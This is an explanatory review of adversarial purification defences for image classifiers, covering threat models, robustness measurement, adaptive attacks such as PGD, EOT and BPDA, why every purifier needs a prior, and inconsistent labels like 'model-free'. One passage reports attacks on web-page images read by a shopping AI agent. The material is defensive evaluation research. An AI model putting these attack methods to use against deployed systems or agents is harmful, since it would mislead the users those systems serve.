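# Can an adversarial purification defence be model-free? Priors in adversarial defences and their consequences for deployment

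## Adversarial examples, purification and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Usually the input is a photograph, the classifier is a neural network that picks one label from a fixed list, and the change is too small for a person to see. Adversarial purification is one family of defences against such inputs. A purifier alters every input to try to remove the malicious change, and the classifier then labels the result.

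Most purifiers rely on a pretrained image generator. Some recent ones use no generator, and their developers call them model-free. Only accuracy figures can show whether omitting the generator helps or hurts, and those figures depend heavily on what the testers allowed the attacker to do.

### How small a change

Write x for the original input (a list of numbers), y for its correct label and f for the classifier. An adversarial example is then

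x′ = x + δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

Here δ is the change, or perturbation, and ε is the largest size the attacker may give it. The bars stand for a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry in absolute value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The most common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers work with those values divided by 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value in the image by up to eight steps, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

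An ℓ2 budget limits the combined change across all of an image's colour values. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could use the whole budget on one value and move it by half its range, or spread it evenly and move each value by about 2.3 steps. Moving every value by eight steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. Each rule allows changes that the other forbids, so a defence that holds under one may fail under the other.

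Nearly all the experiments use one of three public image collections. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same format but a hundred classes, with fewer examples of each. The usual version of ImageNet holds more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, adopted the now customary budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on the two CIFAR sets, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters an image's true label.

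Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why such small changes matter for the simplest kind of classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who changes each input by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by ε × m × n. Each change is negligible, but the total shift can be large because n runs into the thousands. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

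The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add the attacker's goal. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to classify a malicious file as harmless, not the reverse. They point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They concede that norm budgets match real attackers poorly, but argue for keeping them because a defence that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Surviving small perturbations does not show that a defence would survive realistic attacks.

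### What the accuracy figures measure

Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the system labels correctly with its defence in place. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. Ideally, an input would count towards robust accuracy only if the system labelled it correctly for every permitted δ. Nobody can check this exactly for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known.

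Testers measure robustness by running an attack and counting the images that are still classified correctly. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the classifier's error. It changes the image slightly in that direction, brings it back within the allowed limit if the total change is too large, and repeats.

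An attack can miss a harmful δ that exists, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack inflates it. Suppose a system labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and a harmful δ exists for 60 of those 90. The true robust accuracy is 30%, but an attack that succeeds on only 20 of the 60 gives a figure of 70%. Certified methods prove a lower bound instead, but this bound is often far below the true robust accuracy, so most comparisons between defences rely on attacks.

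Attacks can fail for mundane reasons, such as a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that testers don't have to make such choices. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that are still classified correctly after the previous one. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth uses no gradients. AutoAttack lowered the published robustness figures of nearly all of the more than 50 classifiers tested, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence.

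An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with no defence has 94.78% standard accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, according to *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

### Retraining the classifier or cleaning the input

The best-established remedy changes the classifier. Adversarial training shows the network adversarial examples during training, with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

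min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ represents the network's weights, and L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner problem, the attack, is to find the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer problem, training, is to adjust the weights so that the loss stays low even under that change. In practice the two alternate, with a new attack on the current network before each update. The result is a robust classifier that needs no purifier and runs as fast as an ordinary network of the same size.

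Adversarial training has two known drawbacks. The first is lower accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget has 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unattacked images. Some of that gap comes from the choice of network. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss in standard accuracy under the ℓ∞ budgets was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These averages are rough because about half the comparisons use the accuracy of a related architecture. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points.

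The robustness a network gains from adversarial training also depends on the attack used in training. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes had 49.0% robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack and 19.2% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1.0. A network trained against ℓ2 changes had 39.5% under the same ℓ∞ attack and 47.8% under the same ℓ2 attack.

Purification leaves f as it is and puts a function g in front of it. The system's answer becomes

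f(g(x′)).

A very simple g is JPEG compression, which removes fine detail and some of the perturbation with it. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used a more elaborate g, a diffusion model, which is a generator trained to remove added noise step by step. They stress that the classifier doesn't need retraining and that the generator is trained without using the classifier or any particular attack. The owner of an existing system can therefore add the purifier as a separate part.

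A purifier g only has to produce an image that the classifier f labels as it would have labelled the original. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, state this aim as f(g(x + δ)) = f(x), with no requirement that g(x + δ) equal x. Because attacked inputs are not identified in advance, the purifier runs on every input. Any damage it does to clean images therefore lowers standard accuracy, and its running time slows every answer.

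### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the network's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. In a transferred attack, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a substitute classifier and tries them on the real one, which often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Accuracy can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy in the white-box test and more than 64% against the weaker black-box and transferred attacks.

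An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence, including its purifier. With purification, unlike adversarial training, a tester can make the mistake of attacking the classifier f alone, passing the results through the purifier g, and reporting how many it repaired. That measures robustness only against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a purification method, was tested against both an attacker who knows only the classifier and one who also knows the purifier. Carlini and colleagues regard testing against the uninformed attacker as a bare minimum that shows almost nothing about security. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defender should assume the enemy knows the design and keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key or a fresh random draw.

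*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much a test can overstate robustness when the attacker does not know about the purifier. It tested purifiers that need little computation on images of web-shop pages, the kind of input an AI agent reads when it shops for a user. With JPEG compression as the purifier, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. With a purifier that adds random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages and the intervals are wide (for JPEG, 28% to 52% against the unaware attacker and 2% to 17% against the aware one), but they do not overlap.

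Running an attack described as adaptive is not enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences, most of which had come with adaptive tests of their own. They concluded that no fixed recipe works and that the tester has to fit the attack to each defence.

### Attacking through the purifier

A gradient attack on f(g(x′)) has to trace how each colour value affects the output through both g and f. Purifiers obstruct this in two common ways, and testers have a standard technique for getting around each.

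One obstacle is randomness. If g adds fresh noise on every run, a gradient from a single run reflects that run's noise as much as the defence. Expectation over transformation (EOT) runs the system several times on the same image and averages the gradients:

average gradient ≈ (1/n) × [∇f(g₁(x)) + … + ∇f(gₙ(x))],

where g₁ to gₙ are the purifier with n independent draws of its randomness. The attack then looks for a change that works on average over the draws.

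The other obstacle is a step with no usable gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and small changes in the input usually leave the rounded values unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around this. The tester runs the real purifier to obtain its output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Since a purifier changes its input only slightly, g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest approximation is the identity function. The tester then uses the gradient of f at g(x) to approximate the gradient of f(g(x)). This is slightly wrong at each step, but often accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps.

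Both aids are approximations, and if they are too coarse, the attack is weak and the defence appears more robust than it is. AutoAttack alone is not enough to establish a purifier's robustness. The RobustBench ranking relies on AutoAttack and excludes defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because Croce and colleagues knew of no standard test that was reliable for them. Many purifiers have at least one of these properties. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), another purification method, cites several findings that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Its main test is PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step, or 4,000 passes through the purifier for each image.

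Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, warn that BPDA's do-nothing stand-in can be a poor approximation when the purifier runs for many iterations. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) avoids the stand-in by computing the gradient through every purification step, using a method whose memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

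Tests on this scale take a lot of compute, and purification papers commonly measure robust accuracy on 512 randomly chosen images. For a figure near 70%, that sample size alone gives a margin of error of about four points either way, so a lead of one or two points over another method is weak evidence that a method is better.

The formula f(g(x′)) does not specify what information g uses besides x′. The purifier receives x′ but not x or δ, and many pairs of image and perturbation add up to the same x′. A diffusion purifier resolves this ambiguity with what its generator learned from a large collection of images. The 2025 tensor-network method of Lin and colleagues relies, in their words, "solely on the information of the input example". Which information may g use, and what changes when it uses less?

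## Why every purifier needs a prior

An attacked image does not contain enough information to undo the attack. To choose an output, a purifier also needs a prior, meaning any assumption or information, other than the input itself, that makes it prefer one output to another. The argument has four steps:

1. The purifier g receives only x′, with no sign of whether an attack took place.
2. The same x′ can come from different clean images that the classifier f labels differently.
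3. A deterministic purifier produces one output for x′, and f gives that output one label. The label is wrong for at least one of the possible originals.
4. Whatever makes g favour one original over another is not in x′, so it is a prior.

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, call the recovery of x "underdetermined" for this reason. With a budget of 8/255, a colour value that is not close to 0 or 255 could have had any of 17 original values. Across the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, that allows about 10^3780 possible originals.

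Step 2 needs some care, because researchers choose the customary budgets to be too small to change an image's true label. If they succeed, a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog can never lead to the same x′, and a person can tell which animal x′ shows. But that person already knows what cats and dogs look like. Suppose f labels x′ "dog". From the pixel values alone, x′ could be an untouched picture of a dog, in which case g should keep the label, or an attacked picture of a cat, in which case g should change it. Knowledge of what the animals look like distinguishes the two cases, and that knowledge comes from outside x′.

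Even a purifier that returns every input unchanged relies on a prior. It gives the right result when x′ is clean and the wrong one whenever an attack has succeeded, so using it amounts to assuming that nobody attacks.

The conclusion that every purifier needs a prior is modest, because a prior does not have to come from training data. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) restored damaged images with a network that had random starting weights and no training on other images, so its structure was the only prior. A prior can also be easy to miss. Lin and colleagues, whose tensor-network purifier works from the input alone, describe a low-resolution reconstruction of that input as "a crucial prior". The reconstruction comes from the input, but the designers chose to trust coarse structure over fine detail.

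### Two neighbouring pixels

Take two neighbouring grey pixels that reach the purifier as 0.50 and 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The first pixel therefore started somewhere between 0.469 and 0.531, and the second between 0.529 and 0.591. Here are three of the possibilities:

| Original pair | What the attacker did | Difference between the original pixels |
|---|---|---|
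| 0.53 and 0.53 | Created a faint edge on a flat surface | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.56 | Nothing | 0.06 |
| 0.47 and 0.59 | Halved the contrast of a real edge | 0.12 |

All three are consistent with the observed values and the budget. A smoothness assumption leads to 0.53 and 0.53. A common version minimises total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Ulyanov and colleagues give it as a simple example of a prior that favours uniform regions. The result is correct if the pixels show clear sky, but not if they show the edge of a cat's whisker.

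Looking at more of the image helps only if the purifier assumes something about how pixels relate to each other. The attacker may have changed the surrounding pixels too, and using them as evidence about a given pixel assumes that nearby pixels tend to be alike.

### Assumptions about images and about perturbations

Bayes' rule separates the assumptions that a purifier needs. The most probable original is the x that maximises

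log p(x′ | x) + log p(x).

Here p(x) is the probability of x as a clean image before x′ is observed, and p(x′ | x) is the probability that x would reach the purifier as x′. The first term is an assumption about images, and the second is an assumption about perturbations. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) start from this formula in *TARO*, a method that purifies images with a diffusion model.

A norm budget alone excludes some images without ranking the others. If every change within ε is equally likely, p(x′ | x) is the same for every candidate within the budget and zero for the rest, so the ranking depends entirely on p(x). If p(x) is also the same everywhere, all the candidates within the budget tie.

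In the simplest setting that Wesego and Rooshenas describe, the perturbation is Gaussian, so small changes are more likely than large ones. Maximising log p(x′ | x) then means minimising ‖x′ − x‖² / (2σ²), where σ is the typical size of a change. If p(x) is the same everywhere, the best answer is x = x′, so the purifier returns its input unchanged.

To see how the two assumptions interact, add a smoothness penalty to the two-pixel example. The purifier now looks for the values a and b that minimise

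[(a − 0.50)² + (b − 0.56)²] / (2σ²) + λ|a − b|,

where λ sets the strength of the preference for smooth images. The solution raises the first pixel and lowers the second by λσ² each, until they meet at 0.53. If λσ² is 0.01, the output is 0.51 and 0.55. If it is 0.03 or more, the output is 0.53 and 0.53. Only the product matters, so expecting larger perturbations has exactly the same effect as expecting smoother images. A developer who tunes a single "strength" setting on such a purifier is adjusting both assumptions at once, and may fit it to one size of attack without meaning to.

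Either term can be much more elaborate. A pretrained diffusion model can supply p(x), and developers can learn p(x′ | x) from adversarial examples, which makes the defence depend on the attacks they used. The split also applies when the attacker does something other than add δ. *NAPPure* (2025) handles changes such as warping an image, and searches for the clean image and the warp settings together. One term in its objective measures how probable the image is, and another penalises very large perturbations.

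Many purifiers compute no probabilities but still depend on assumptions of both kinds. JPEG compression, for instance, works as a purifier only if the content that matters for the label is mostly coarse and the perturbation is mostly fine.

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

Learning algorithms face the same difficulty. Many different rules fit any finite set of examples, and the examples alone do not determine which rule will hold for new cases. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Gordon and DesJardins quote and broaden this definition in a 1995 survey. Bias in this sense is now usually called inductive bias. A purifier's prior plays the same role in choosing among the images inside the budget.

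The no-free-lunch theorems are the best-known formal results about inductive bias. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed, loosely speaking, that for any two learning algorithms there are "as many" problems on which the first makes fewer errors on unseen cases as problems on which the second does.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with somebody who tries to predict, on each of three mornings, whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier breakfasts turned out. There are eight possible sequences of good and bad breakfasts. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight, every rule is wrong half the time, including one that always predicts the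 opposite of what happened before.

That average counts every sequence as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about future ones, so it is no surprise that no method can learn. The theorems therefore do not show that all algorithms perform equally well in practice. Wolpert agrees, and writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the theorems should not be taken as an argument for a uniform distribution over problems. But he adds that a non-uniform distribution doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm. Performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the problems that arise.

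A weaker statement holds without the uniform distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that every purely data-driven algorithm does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well, so none is universal.

These theorems are about learning from labelled examples, so they do not apply directly to a purifier that handles one image at a time, and the four-step argument does not depend on them. They still help in judging how much the argument proves, because showing that every purifier has a prior does not show that all priors are equally good or that each dataset needs its own.

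*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to think that one prior can serve many purposes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all random data are incompressible, with at most one string in 512 having a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, but real datasets compress well. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on airline delays for example, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The researchers could still prove that the networks would generalise to unseen cases, because the networks favour simple rules and simple rules fit the tables.

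The theorems therefore do not rule out a purifier with one fixed, generic prior that works on many collections of photographs. However, Goldblum and colleagues distinguish their question from the question of adversarial inputs. An attacker looks specifically for inputs that cause a usually successful bias to fail.

A result closer to purification comes from inverse problems, in which a method reconstructs an image from incomplete measurements. According to *The troublesome kernel* (2020), a method that accurately recovers two very different images from nearly identical measurements must be unstable, because it has to turn a tiny difference in the measurements into a large difference in the output. Some inputs will therefore lead it to false positives and false negatives.

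Purifiers face a similar trade-off. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are clean images within ε of each other and that f labels them differently. If g leaves both unchanged, an attacker who starts with x₁ can submit x₂. If g turns x₂ into x₁, it blocks that attack but also changes the label of every genuine x₂. With a good prior, g changes the rarer image, and x₂ may be so unlike a natural photograph that changing it causes almost no errors on genuine inputs.

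### Is it enough to preserve the label?

A purifier has to preserve only the label of x, which is easier than recovering x itself but still requires a prior. If f gives every image within ε of x′ the same label, then f(x′) already equals f(x) and no purification is needed. If f labels some of those images differently, the purifier has to favour one label over another.

Aiming to recover the correct label instead of the original image can change the best answer. Suppose a prior leaves three possible originals, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and f labels the first "dog" and the other two "cat". The most probable original is the dog, but the most probable label is "cat", at 0.6. Finding the most probable label takes the same assumptions about images and perturbations as finding the most probable image, plus knowledge of how f labels the candidates. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based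 Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) draws on the classifier in this way, using its confidence to guide a diffusion purifier.

Shi and colleagues also tried to relax the problem this way, by looking for any image within the attacker's budget of x′ on which the classifier's error is small. They noted that this is still unsolvable, because neither the true label nor the budget is known when an input arrives. They therefore trained the network jointly on classification and a second task that needs no label, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Their purifier adjusts each input to reduce the error on the second task.

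The same error helps to set the unknown budget. The purifier tries several limits on its changes and keeps the smallest one that minimises the error. In the reported tests, this limit was slightly larger than the attacker's ε. The defence assumes that perturbations which mislead the classifier also disturb the substitute task. This assumption is a prior, and the network learned part of it from its training data.

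### Can randomness replace a prior?

A purifier could also avoid favouring any one original by choosing at random, but this wouldn't raise the limit on its average accuracy. Suppose there are two possible originals with different labels, and the purified image receives the first label with probability q. The purifier is then right with probability q in one case and at most 1 − q in the other, so its average over the two cases is at most one half, the same limit as for a deterministic purifier. Randomness can only spread the errors more evenly between the cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same point about learning algorithms that predict probabilities. Cautious predictions make very good and very bad results rarer, but the average stays at one half.

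Random noise can still hide the perturbation. If two images differ by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to every colour value, even the best possible test can tell which image a noisy copy came from only 69% of the time. But the noise hides genuine detail of the same size just as well. Nie and colleagues found that the noise has to be strong enough to remove the perturbation and weak enough to preserve the content that determines the label. Their diffusion model then fills in the lost detail from what it learned in training. The prior lies both in that model and in the chosen amount of noise, which reflects an assumption about how large perturbations are compared with the content.

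### Why adversarial changes are harder to remove than noise

Very simple priors are enough to reduce Gaussian noise. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging four neighbouring pixels halves it and leaves smooth areas almost unchanged. Gaussian noise also has little effect on any particular pattern. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, noise with standard deviation s has a total ℓ2 length of about √3,072 × s, or 55s, but its typical size along any single direction is only s. An attacker can put a perturbation of the same total length entirely into the direction that affects the classifier most.

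Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a deeper difference. They define a feature φ as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y · φ(x) > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful under the worst permitted perturbation:

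average of [ min over δ of y · φ(x + δ) ] > 0.

Many features could be useful without being robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using them because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can then reverse them with a small δ.

To test whether adversarial perturbations carry such features, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a new target class at random. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting images look like mislabelled photographs. A new classifier trained on them reached 63.3% accuracy on normal photographs with correct labels, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

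In a harder version, they chose the target class according to the original one, so the visible content of the images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still reached 43.7%. It can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in clean photographs and help identify what those photographs show. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

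This is a problem for a purifier that keeps whatever is typical of natural images, because some of the perturbation is typical too. Lin and colleagues ran into it with tensor networks, which compress an image into a small number of components. Fitting the components as closely as possible to the attacked image restored the perturbation along with the content, so they had to change the objective.

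Some adversarial examples are instead "bugs", which exploit a quirk of one particular network. To identify them, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation that fooled the original network also changed the output of the other four. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had little effect on the other networks. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

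Bugs are also easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples that did not transfer to the other networks, then applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. These changes restored the correct label for 85.7% of them, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. A purifier with a crude prior may therefore work against very small perturbations, where bugs are common, but fail at the usual budget, where almost every attack on an ordinary classifier uses real features.

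Fragile features are hard to remove completely from images. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust classifier to rebuild the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features it relied on remained informative. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier with some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their classifier had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. At 8/255 it had only 2.0%, while a classifier with full adversarial training had 61.6%. Most of the attacks that succeeded at 8/255 again used fragile features, which had survived in the rebuilt images.

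One possible reason is that robust and fragile features overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes fragile features that respond to small patterns. These patterns look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with the larger patterns that robust features respond to. If so, a purifier cannot remove all the small patterns without damaging content the classifier needs.

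Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human-centred phenomenon. People regard the shape of an ear as content and an invisible texture as interference, but both predict the label, and ordinary training does not make a classifier favour the ear. A defence has to add this human preference, by training the classifier differently or by building the preference into a purifier.

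## What model-free, training-free and attack-agnostic mean

Every purifier has a prior, so "model-free" cannot mean free of assumptions. It is one of five labels that researchers use for what a defence does without, and they use all five inconsistently. Each label is most informative in a narrow sense:

- A model-free purifier contains no pretrained generator.
- A training-free defence requires no new training by the person who installs it, though it may use weights that somebody else trained.
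- A data-free defence requires no access to the training images of the protected classifier, which is the classifier that receives the purified input.
- A zero-shot defence has no part that learned to purify images. Any trained parts learned another task, such as generating pictures.
- An attack-agnostic defence is one that its developers designed and tuned without knowing the attack's type, norm or size.

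Training here means fitting weights to a collection of examples before the defence goes into use. A purifier that instead fits parameters to each input as it arrives counts as training-free. The tensor-network purifier of Lin and colleagues works this way. They call it training-free when discussing its limitations, but "a form of Test-Time Training" when explaining why it is slow.

### None of the labels implies another

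Some defences fit only some of the five definitions, so the labels can't be used interchangeably. JPEG compression fits all five as long as nobody tunes its quality setting against an attack.

*DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) describes a defence for classifiers whose training images are private or proprietary. A detector flags suspicious images, and a filter removes the fine detail from only those images. The defence has no generator and does not need the classifier's training images, but its detector needs training on attacked images.

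Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested image quilting, among other transformations, in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. Quilting rebuilds the input from small patches of clean images stored in a database (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). It needs no generator or training, but it is not data-free if the patches come from the classifier's training images.

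Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, purify images with existing generators such as StyleGAN2. They keep an image's coarse features and replace its fine ones with random new ones. They call the procedure "completely training-free", which is true for the installer because the generators are already trained. To decide how much to replace at each level of detail, they propose either a rule of thumb or a search for the settings that work best on attacked images. A defence tuned by this search is no longer attack-agnostic.

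*FlowPure* (2025) uses another kind of generator, a normalising flow built specifically for purification. One version can draw on known attacks. The other relies on Gaussian noise and is attack-agnostic but not zero-shot.

| Defence | Model-free | Training-free | Data-free | Zero-shot | Attack-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with a detector trained on attacked images | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
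| Quilting with patches from the classifier's training images | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| StyleGAN2 with settings tuned on attacked images | No | Yes | Depends on the tuning images | Yes | No |
| Gaussian version of FlowPure, downloaded ready-trained | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diffusion model that the installer trains on the classifier's training images | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

For any two labels, at least one of these defences has the first without the second.

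### Conflicting usage

Researchers disagree most directly about diffusion models. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) sorts purifiers into training-based and diffusion-based methods, and says that the diffusion-based ones need neither training nor access to the training set. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sorts them the same way and calls the diffusion-based ones "training-agnostic". Someone installing the purifier can download existing weights. For its CIFAR-10 experiments, *Divide and Conquer* used a generator that NVIDIA had trained for CIFAR-10. The person installing it doesn't need the training set, but the purifier still depends on what the generator learned from it.

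*ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) classifies diffusion purifiers, including that of Nie and colleagues, as requiring an external model to be trained. Comparisons therefore differ on whether the same defence needs training.

The 2025 division is also hard to defend by its own criteria. Pei, Ma and colleagues count Defense-GAN, a 2018 purifier built on an older type of generator, as training-based, while Serez and colleagues describe the same approach as using a pretrained generator. The older and newer types of generator both learn from clean images, and an installer can download either if somebody has published the weights.

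The "zero" in ZeroPur means that the method requires no training of an external model, an auxiliary function or the classifier. But it uses the classifier's internal features and gradients to decide how to change each image, so it relies on what the classifier learned from labelled data. Its results also depend on how the classifier was trained. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 68.60% with a normally trained classifier and 82.76% with one trained on more heavily altered images, while standard accuracy fell from 91.81% to 85.02%. Liu and colleagues mark both results as requiring no classifier training because they take the classifier as given. Anyone deploying ZeroPur with a normally trained classifier would have to retrain that classifier to get the higher robust accuracy.

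Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, calls a defence training-free if it leaves the classifier's parameters unchanged and alters the input or its internal representation. Taken literally, this definition would include a purifier that took weeks to train.

"Zero-shot" has at least three meanings. Serez and colleagues use it for a generator that purifies images without having been trained to do so. Fu uses it for a classifier, such as CLIP, that can recognise classes it wasn't specifically trained on by matching images to written descriptions. Lin and colleagues use it for defences that avoid extra training data. They include the masked autoencoder among their "untrained" examples, although such a network normally learns to fill in hidden parts of images by training on a large collection of them.

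"Data-free" can describe a defence that uses a lot of data. The full version of DAD takes four steps:

1. Train a substitute classifier on any available labelled dataset.
2. Attack that classifier to produce adversarial examples.
3. Train a detector to tell the clean images from the attacked ones.
4. Adapt the detector to the protected classifier, using unlabelled test images, both clean and attacked.

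An installer with a ready-made detector can skip the first three steps, but the fourth still needs images. The follow-up paper, *DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023), also covers "data-efficient" settings, such as semi-supervised classification.

### An inventory of information sources

A list of every source a purifier draws on is more informative than any label. The table below includes sources regardless of who collected the data or paid for the training. "Test-like data" means images similar to those the developers report results on.

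| Purifier | Generator weights | Unlabelled clean images | Labelled images | Access to the classifier | Knowledge of the attack | Settings tuned on test-like data | Assumptions fixed by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | None | None | None, unless somebody retrains the classifier on compressed images | None | None | Possibly the quality level | Coarse content matters more than fine detail |
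| Untrained network | None | None | None | None | None | Possibly the stopping point | The network's structure favours natural-looking images |
| Tensor-network purification | None | None | None | None | None | One group of settings for all datasets | A low-resolution version is more trustworthy than the full image |
| ZeroPur | None | None | Through the classifier's weights | Internal features and gradients | Size | Loss weights for each dataset and classifier | Blurring points towards natural images |
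| Diffusion purification | Yes | Through the generator's weights | None in the basic method | None in the basic method | None, though the noise level assumes a rough size | Often the noise level | Noise can hide the perturbation before it hides the content |

Individual versions of a defence can add other sources of prior knowledge. Guo and colleagues found that some of their transformations, including quilting, worked particularly well when the classifier had been trained on transformed images. The purifier in *Divide and Conquer* uses the classifier's activations to add more noise where the classifier's attention is highest. The frequency-domain method of Pei, Ma and colleagues keeps the coarse part of the input during diffusion, which adds an assumption much like JPEG's to what the generator has learned.

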